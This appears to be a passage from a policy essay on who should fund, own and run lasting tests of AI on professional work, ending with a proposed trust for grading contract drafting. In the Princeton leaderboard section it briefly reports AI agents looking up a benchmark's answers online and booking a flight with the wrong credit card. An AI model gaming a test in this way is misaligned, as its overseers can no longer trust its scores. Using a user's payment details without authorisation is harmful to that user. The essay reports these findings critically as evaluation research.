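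A standing service, such as NIST's face tests, keeps its staff, data and methods from one round to the next. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) reports that NIST used to run the tests every two to four years and began accepting software at any time in 2017, after companies asked for more frequent evaluations. A researcher with a three-year grant couldn't promise such ongoing testing. But a standing service needs money every year, and it may keep running a familiar test that is no longer useful.

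Free computing is the least helpful of these for professional tests, because experts' time costs far more than running an automated grader. Computing matters more for tests of AI agents, which can use hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens. But a public computer can't run a closed model, and governments often intend the computing for people who build AI. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026), for instance, describes British funding that goes to open source developers.

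The best way to fund tests of professional work is probably a grant to develop the method, followed by a long contract or a standing service to write and run new tasks. The grant could be small, since most of the cost comes later.

### Stale tests, politics and subsidies

Some public tests have become less useful over time. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search but told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had declined since the early 2000s because its collections were too small compared with those of search companies. Some of NIST's face tests have become too easy for the best software. ROC (2024), a face recognition company, complained that it was unclear what errors remained in these tests and asked for a harder one using video.

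Private tests go stale too, as FrontierMath did, but updating a test costs much less than building one. At $1,500 a task for writing and review, replacing 200 of 500 legal tasks would cost $300,000 a year. The tester could run the old and new tasks side by side for one round to keep the scores comparable, then publish the old ones so that lawyers could check them. TREC changed more thoroughly, dropping both of its original tracks by 2000 and adding others.

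A public service can also stop for a while. Biometric Update reported that NIST paused its face and iris tests in 2025 for a system upgrade. Paying a second organisation to keep a copy of the tasks and run them when necessary would reduce this risk, but it would also add another place from which the tasks could leak.

Political priorities are harder to deal with, because a government that dislikes a subject can stop funding tests of it without disputing a result. In May 2026, NIST renamed its AI safety consortium and planned to ask existing members to sign amendments reflecting its "refocused direction", according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

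NIST's face recognition tests are a fairly encouraging example, because they have continued under presidents of both parties. NIST also published its findings on race and sex even though they were awkward for federal agencies that use the technology. A test of tax returns would probably attract little political interest, but a test of immigration advice might attract a lot. Governments could protect such tests by fixing the list of subjects for several years, publishing the method before each round and committing to release every result. Funding from more than one country would also help, although each country would still want tasks that fit its own laws.

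Vendors also benefit from public tests. IBM said that taking part in TREC had improved its products. In August 2026 the face recognition company Idemia advertised that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest scenarios, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). But every competitor could enter on the same terms. Customers benefit too when a vendor uses a public test to improve its product, or when a low score helps them avoid a bad one.

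The government could recover part of the cost by charging developers a levy or a flat entry fee. A fee of $50,000 for each of 20 models would cover $1 million of the legal test's $2.75 million cost. The fee would give the tester little reason to be lenient as long as the government set it, developers paid before seeing their scores, and the tester could buy ordinary access to any model whose developer refused to enter. Universities and small companies could enter free, since a fee that kept them out would leave buyers with fewer products to compare.

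## Which institutions could build lasting tests of professional work

A grant, a levy or an entry fee can pay for a test of professional work, but an institution has to own and maintain it. The institution's income shouldn't depend on the results. The institution needs practising experts, secure storage for the tasks, and enough staff to replace some of them every year. Lawyers or doctors have to respect the institution, or they will ignore its scores. It also needs access to the models, some of which cost a lot to run.

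### University centres

Universities have built some of the most careful tests of AI but struggle to keep them running. Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) began in 2022 with 42 kinds of task and published almost every question, answer and scoring script. Since 1 June 2026, under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the software working when they have time, and nobody adds new evaluations to the leaderboards. The policy doesn't give a reason. A hospital that relied on HELM's scores will find none there for later models. NIST, by contrast, has kept its face recognition tests going since 2000.

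HELM also depended partly on vendors. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind it, lists Google and two foundations among its supporters and thanks OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others for free model use or computing. In December 2025 the centre published an Arabic leaderboard produced with the vendor Arabic.AI. Arabic.AI's model ranked first, according to Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard*. The leaderboard used established tests, so the company didn't write the questions, but a vendor that helps choose the tests can still favour those that suit its model.

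MedHELM, a medical project built on HELM's software, comes closer to a test of professional work. Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties reviewed its list of what medical staff do (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*). The final list has 121 tasks, from suggesting a diagnosis to assigning billing codes, and 37 benchmarks cover its main areas. Fourteen of the benchmarks are private, mostly because they use patients' records. Outsiders can submit a model, which Stanford runs in its own secure system.

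General rankings were a poor guide to medical ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was at the 86th percentile on general leaderboards and the 44th on MedHELM, although with only nine models, a drop of a few places changes the percentile a lot.

MedHELM's marking is less convincing. Three of the nine AI models under test also graded the written answers. Their grades agreed with clinicians' slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that check covered only 56 answers. The journal also took from June 2025 to January 2026 to publish the paper, and by then GPT-4o and several of the other models were already old.

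Several of the people behind MedHELM work for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, whose o3-mini model tied for first place. Nigam Shah, the paper's senior author, co-founded the health technology company Atropos Health. These commercial interests don't suggest that anyone changed a score, but a hospital should know about them. MedHELM has its own developers, so it may outlast HELM.

Princeton's leaderboard for AI agents had a tighter budget. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 runs for about $40,000. The team left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing test because it would have cost about $20,000 more. The money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and OpenAI provided free use of its models.

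The Princeton team learned a lot for what it spent by reading what the agents did as well as counting their successes. It found that the official software for a customer-service test contained examples from the test. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online, and others used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Universities are good at this kind of work, so they should help design professional tests and check whether the tests measure the right thing. But a university that depends on three-year grants shouldn't be the only owner of a test that professionals will need for 20 years.

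### Licensing examiners and professional societies

Licensing examiners already do much of what a lasting test requires. In the United States, the National Board of Medical Examiners helps run the licensing exam for doctors, the National Conference of Bar Examiners writes the bar exam that most states use, and the American Institute of CPAs writes the exam for accountants. They recruit practitioners to write questions, and they keep the questions secret, try out new ones and retire old ones. They rely heavily on candidates' fees, which come in every year regardless of how well an AI model performs.

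Examiners' existing questions would be of little use for comparing models. Bedi and colleagues note that models now score about 99% on one set of medical exam questions. Examiners would need tasks closer to daily practice, and their record with such tasks is mixed. The bar examiners have a performance test that gives candidates a file of documents and 90 minutes to write a document such as a memo to a senior lawyer. This format would adapt well to testing AI. But in January 2021 the medical examiners abandoned an exam in which actors played patients, which was expensive to run but was the part of the licensing exam most like a doctor's daily work.

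An established examiner can also produce a bad test when it changes its methods in a hurry. In February 2025 California replaced the national multiple-choice questions on its bar exam with its own, partly to save money. Many candidates had serious technical problems. The State Bar later disclosed that a contractor had used AI to help write 23 of the 171 scored questions.

Examiners and professional societies also have a stake in AI scoring badly. If a model drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer, firms may hire fewer juniors, and fewer people will pay to take the bar exam. A society that lobbies for lawyers and depends on their dues has a more direct interest. The American Institute of CPAs has both interests, because it represents accountants and writes their exam. Some professionals would prefer high scores, though. Large accounting firms sell AI services, and a law firm's partners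 can earn more if AI lets them do the same work with fewer staff.

A panel of lawyers could favor its own interests without cheating, for example by deducting many points for a missing citation that no client would read. The best check is to have the panel mark experienced lawyers' drafts in the same way, with the names removed. If those drafts met the panel's standard only 55% of the time, the panel couldn't present a model's 50% as proof that AI is incompetent.

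Examiners have little experience testing AI models. They would need to keep AI tasks separate from the human exam so that developers never receive the exam's questions.

### Industry consortia

MLCommons, a consortium whose members include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, has a good record of renewing its tests. Its annual tests of how fast hardware runs AI began in 2018, and companies that enter can check one another's results. It also runs a safety test, AILuminate, which has public practice questions and hidden official ones. Competitors have good reason to catch each other cheating, but less reason to insist on a test that would embarrass all of them. A consortium of technology companies also has no special standing with lawyers or doctors.

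The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) tried to bring vendors and professionals together. Its founding partners included Amazon, Google, Mayo Clinic and Stanford (Pennic, 2024, *Amazon, CVS, Google, Mayo Clinic, Stanford Others Join Coalition for Health AI*). CHAI's leaders wanted a network of about 30 assurance labs to test medical AI before hospitals bought it.

Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024 and were still asking who the labs' customers would be, who would pay and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year. CHAI dropped its plan for the labs early in 2025 but did not announce this until June.

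Anderson now calls the labs a mistake and says that doctors and nurses turned out to care more about monitoring AI after it was bought. One well-resourced hospital was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. But CHAI never offered hospitals a working network of labs at a known price, so its experience is weak evidence that hospitals don't want independent tests.

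CHAI's funding would have been a problem even if the labs had opened. Founding health systems pledged $1.25 million, and some start-ups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. CHAI would therefore have earned more when those companies sold more, while helping hospitals decide which products to trust. Requiring its members to agree may also have favoured vendors. Gizmodo reported that working groups from both sides settled on a minimum level of disclosure for AI products, which describes training data only in general terms.

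Political support didn't last either. In 2024, two federal health officials were non-voting members of CHAI's board. After the change of administration, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition.

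One part of the plan survived. In 2025 CHAI partnered with the company BeeKeeperAI to test heart failure models from different vendors on data from two medical schools, inside a secure system, which is a sensible way to protect patients' records. CHAI now mostly publishes guidance, such as an October 2026 playbook for hospitals adopting new AI tools. Anyone who tries again should settle who pays and how to handle conflicts of interest before promising any labs.

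### Commercial testers and insurers

Commercial testers can hire experts and write new tasks quickly. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, Forum AI, which builds automated graders, aims to keep 65% of its questions the same from one round to the next so it can compare scores over time. It replaces some of the rest as the subject changes. Before experts join its panels, they assess practice cases, some deliberately ambiguous, to show how carefully they reason.

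Commercial testers also build on academic work. According to CHAI's *Pacific AI*, the company Pacific AI doesn't develop models itself and was the first to include MedHELM in a product. The service is convenient for customers, but MedHELM still depends on Stanford for new private tasks.

Some commercial testers depend on vendors for sales, as Arena does. Vendor ownership is another risk. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which ranks Meta's models against competitors'. A developer could also buy a tester outright and get its secret tasks. A funder could protect the tasks by requiring the tester to hand them to a nonprofit if it changes owners.

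American car insurers already fund a good public test in another field. Their Insurance Institute for Highway Safety buys most of the cars it crashes from dealers, so manufacturers can't send it a specially strengthened one. In 2012 it introduced a harder test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. The first 11 cars tested were all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, and only three earned one of the top two ratings.

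Malpractice insurers could also build tests of legal AI, since their claims records show which mistakes cost clients the most. But they would care less about a clumsy draft that nobody sues over, and lawyers might distrust a test run by the companies that set their premiums.

Underwriters Laboratories, which tests product safety, began in 1894 with support from insurers and later relied on fees from the companies whose products it tested. That arrangement is easier to defend for electrical goods, because a standard can state exactly how hot a part may get. Grading an AI system's work on a contract involves many more close calls, which the tester could settle in a client's favour.

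### Secret questions, public design

Whoever runs a professional test has to decide what to publish. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues want a benchmark's content kept private and its design made public. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design is a statement of what the test should measure, with evidence that it does.

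Test results can be misleading when the questions are public. GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming contest but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers.

They also draw on economic theory about hiding how a score is calculated. Suppose a legal test covers contract review and drafting. If a vendor knows that review counts for 80% of the score, it will work mainly on review. If the tester announces that it will choose at random whether review counts for 80% or 20%, a cautious vendor will improve both. In the economists' model, random weights can work better than announced fixed weights when the vendor dislikes risk and knows better than the tester which skill it can improve more easily.

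Truong and colleagues' favourite precedent is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret and supervises the exam. It publishes a description of what the exam covers, along with studies of how well scores predict university grades for different groups of students. Specialists check how each question performs, and outsiders review the exam.

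Secret questions will lose their value faster in an AI test than in a student exam, because a student can remember only a few questions, while a closed model's developer receives all of them. Even the SAT has had leaks. In August 2018, American students reportedly took a version that had already circulated in Asia.

The SAT's studies are worth copying, but an AI test needs an outcome for its scores to predict. For contract software, researchers could record how much lawyers have to correct each product's drafts in ordinary work over the three months after the test. If products with higher scores needed just as much correction as those with lower scores, the test would be measuring the wrong thing.

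The other four case studies are NIST's face recognition tests, HELM, Arena and Scale's private leaderboards. NIST's tests come closest to the proposal, while HELM's questions are public and Scale reveals rather little about the design of its leaderboards. These examples make the proposal plausible but don't prove that it works, because the paper doesn't measure whether such tests give more accurate scores.

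Truong and colleagues are also inconsistent about scoring, since they list scoring rules as private content but elsewhere want the scoring criteria public. For professional work, the main rules should be public, because a hospital needs to know whether a model can recommend a fatal dose and still score 90%. The tester can keep the detailed criteria for each task secret, because they would give away the answer.

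Publishing old tasks would recover some of the benefits of an open test. Guha and colleagues point out that people can find mistakes in a public benchmark and build on it, including groups that couldn't afford to make their own.

### Choosing an owner

The table rates the candidates on the six requirements. The ratings are rough, and individual organisations will differ.

| Candidate | Independent income | Practising experts | Secure tasks | Yearly renewal | Professional standing | Model access |
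|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centres | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair | Fair |
| Licensing examiners | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Professional societies | Fair | Strong | Weak | Fair | Strong | Weak |
| Industry consortia | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Strong |
| Commercial testers | Weak | Strong | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair |
| Insurers | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak |

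Licensing examiners look best placed to build lasting tests of professional work, but they know little about AI models and have an interest in the models scoring low. A sensible arrangement would use the examiners' staff and security but give ownership of the tests to a body that the profession doesn't control.

### A test of contract work

A test could cover commercial contracts under New York law, which businesses elsewhere often choose for their agreements. In a typical task, an AI product would get a 40-page software agreement, a client's instructions and an email from the other side. It would have to mark up the agreement and write a short note on the main risks.

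A nonprofit trust owns the tasks. It pays the bar examiners to store them and recruit lawyers, and it can move the tasks elsewhere if the examiners do a bad job. Practising lawyers hold four of the nine seats on the trust's board. Business clients, a legal aid organisation and measurement researchers hold the other five, and vendors and data suppliers have none. A university team publishes the test design and checks whether a product's score predicts how much correction its drafts need in real use.

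**Payment.** Each task takes 15 hours to write and review at $200 an hour, so the first 500 tasks cost $1.5 million, which a government grant covers. Replacing 200 tasks a year costs $600,000. The trust tests 20 products twice a year. In each test of a product, an automated grader marks every answer, and two lawyers check 140 of the answers, each spending an hour per answer. This grading costs about $2.25 million a year. Staff, security, appeals and research cost another $850,000, so the yearly budget is $3.7 million.

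| Source of yearly income | Amount |
|---|---|
| $1 from each of about 1.3 million American lawyers, through licence fees | $1.3 million |
| Flat fee of $30,000 for each of 40 tests | $1.2 million |
| Government grant, fixed for several years | $1.2 million |

A vendor that pays for four tests contributes $120,000, about 3% of the budget, so it can't do much damage by leaving. If every vendor refused to pay, the trust could still run about half the tests. Getting state authorities to agree to collect the dollar from lawyers may be the hardest part of the plan.

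**Grading.** One of the two lawyers usually represents suppliers and the other customers, because the two sides may disagree about what makes a good clause. Neither lawyer can see which product wrote an answer, and some answers come from human lawyers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends testing evaluators' skills, as forensic laboratories do with their staff. The trust tests its graders every year with contracts that contain planted mistakes. Automated graders don't mark products built on models from their own developers.

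The trust publishes two main results for each product. One is the share of drafts a lawyer could send to a client after light editing. The other is the share with a serious error, such as giving up a right the client had insisted on keeping.

**Submission.** The trust buys products on the open market. Where vendors' terms allow it, the trust uses accounts they won't recognise. A vendor can also enter a product shortly before release, but no more than once every four months. The vendor has to confirm in writing that customers will get the same version, and it can't withdraw after the test begins. The trust publishes every score.

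Vendors could still save the questions from earlier rounds, so the trust compares each product's scores on 300 old tasks and 200 new ones. Chance alone could produce a gap of about nine points, and a larger gap might only mean that the new tasks are harder. But if one product scores 15 points lower on the new tasks while its competitors score three points lower, its vendor probably prepared for the old ones.

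**Appeals.** A vendor has 20 days to challenge its marks on up to 25 tasks, and the trust labels the score as under appeal in the meantime. The vendor's lawyers read the detailed criteria in a supervised room, and the trust retires those tasks afterwards. Three contract lawyers and a measurement expert decide the appeal. None of them took part in the original marking. The trust pays them from a reserve, as *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes for disputed findings.

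If the vendor wins its appeal, the trust regrades that task for every product. Otherwise, vendors that could afford many appeals would gain an advantage by correcting only the mistakes that hurt them. Anyone who finds a serious fault in a published task can also appeal, including a lawyer who thinks a product scored too high.

**Retirement.** The trust replaces 200 tasks a year, so an average task lasts two and a half years. It retires a task at once if the law changes or the task leaks. It also checks any task that weak products pass more often than strong ones, because the answer key may be wrong. When nearly every product passes a task, the trust usually replaces it, but keeps a few that catch rare and serious errors. It publishes retired tasks with their criteria and sample answers so that a small law firm can try them on its own product.

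### What the three sides would change

People who favour developer funding, evaluators who take no money from developers, or public authority could all accept much of this design, though each group would change different parts of it.

| Part | Developer funding with safeguards | No money from those tested | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Add technical advisers from vendors | Keep the trust | License the trust or replace it with a public body |
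| Payment | Vendors pay most of the cost | Replace entry fees with donations or a pooled fund | Set a compulsory levy by law |
| Grading | Give vendors more detail about their mistakes | Exclude lawyers with recent vendor work | Set official qualifications for graders |
| Submission | Let vendors choose what to enter | Buy every product anonymously | Require vendors of high-risk products to take part |
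| Appeals | Let vendors respond before publication | Keep the independent panel | Let a regulator or court make the final decision |
| Retirement | Release old tasks sooner, for training | Keep the schedule | Keep copies for later investigations |

Letting vendors pay most of the cost would do fairly little harm if the trust still set the fee, chose the graders and published every result. It would make the trust less secure, though, because a few large vendors could withdraw together. Letting vendors choose which products to enter would be much worse, since they could leave out the ones most likely to fail.

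A complete ban on vendor funding would cost the trust a third of its income and remove a rather small conflict of interest. The ban would be worthwhile if donors or taxpayers replaced the $1.2 million, but not if the trust had to test half as many products.

Compulsory testing would help most with products that the trust can't buy, such as a system a vendor built for one court or one large law firm. The trust doesn't need a new law to test products on the open market, so it could start with those and ask legislators for help if vendors changed their terms to forbid testing.
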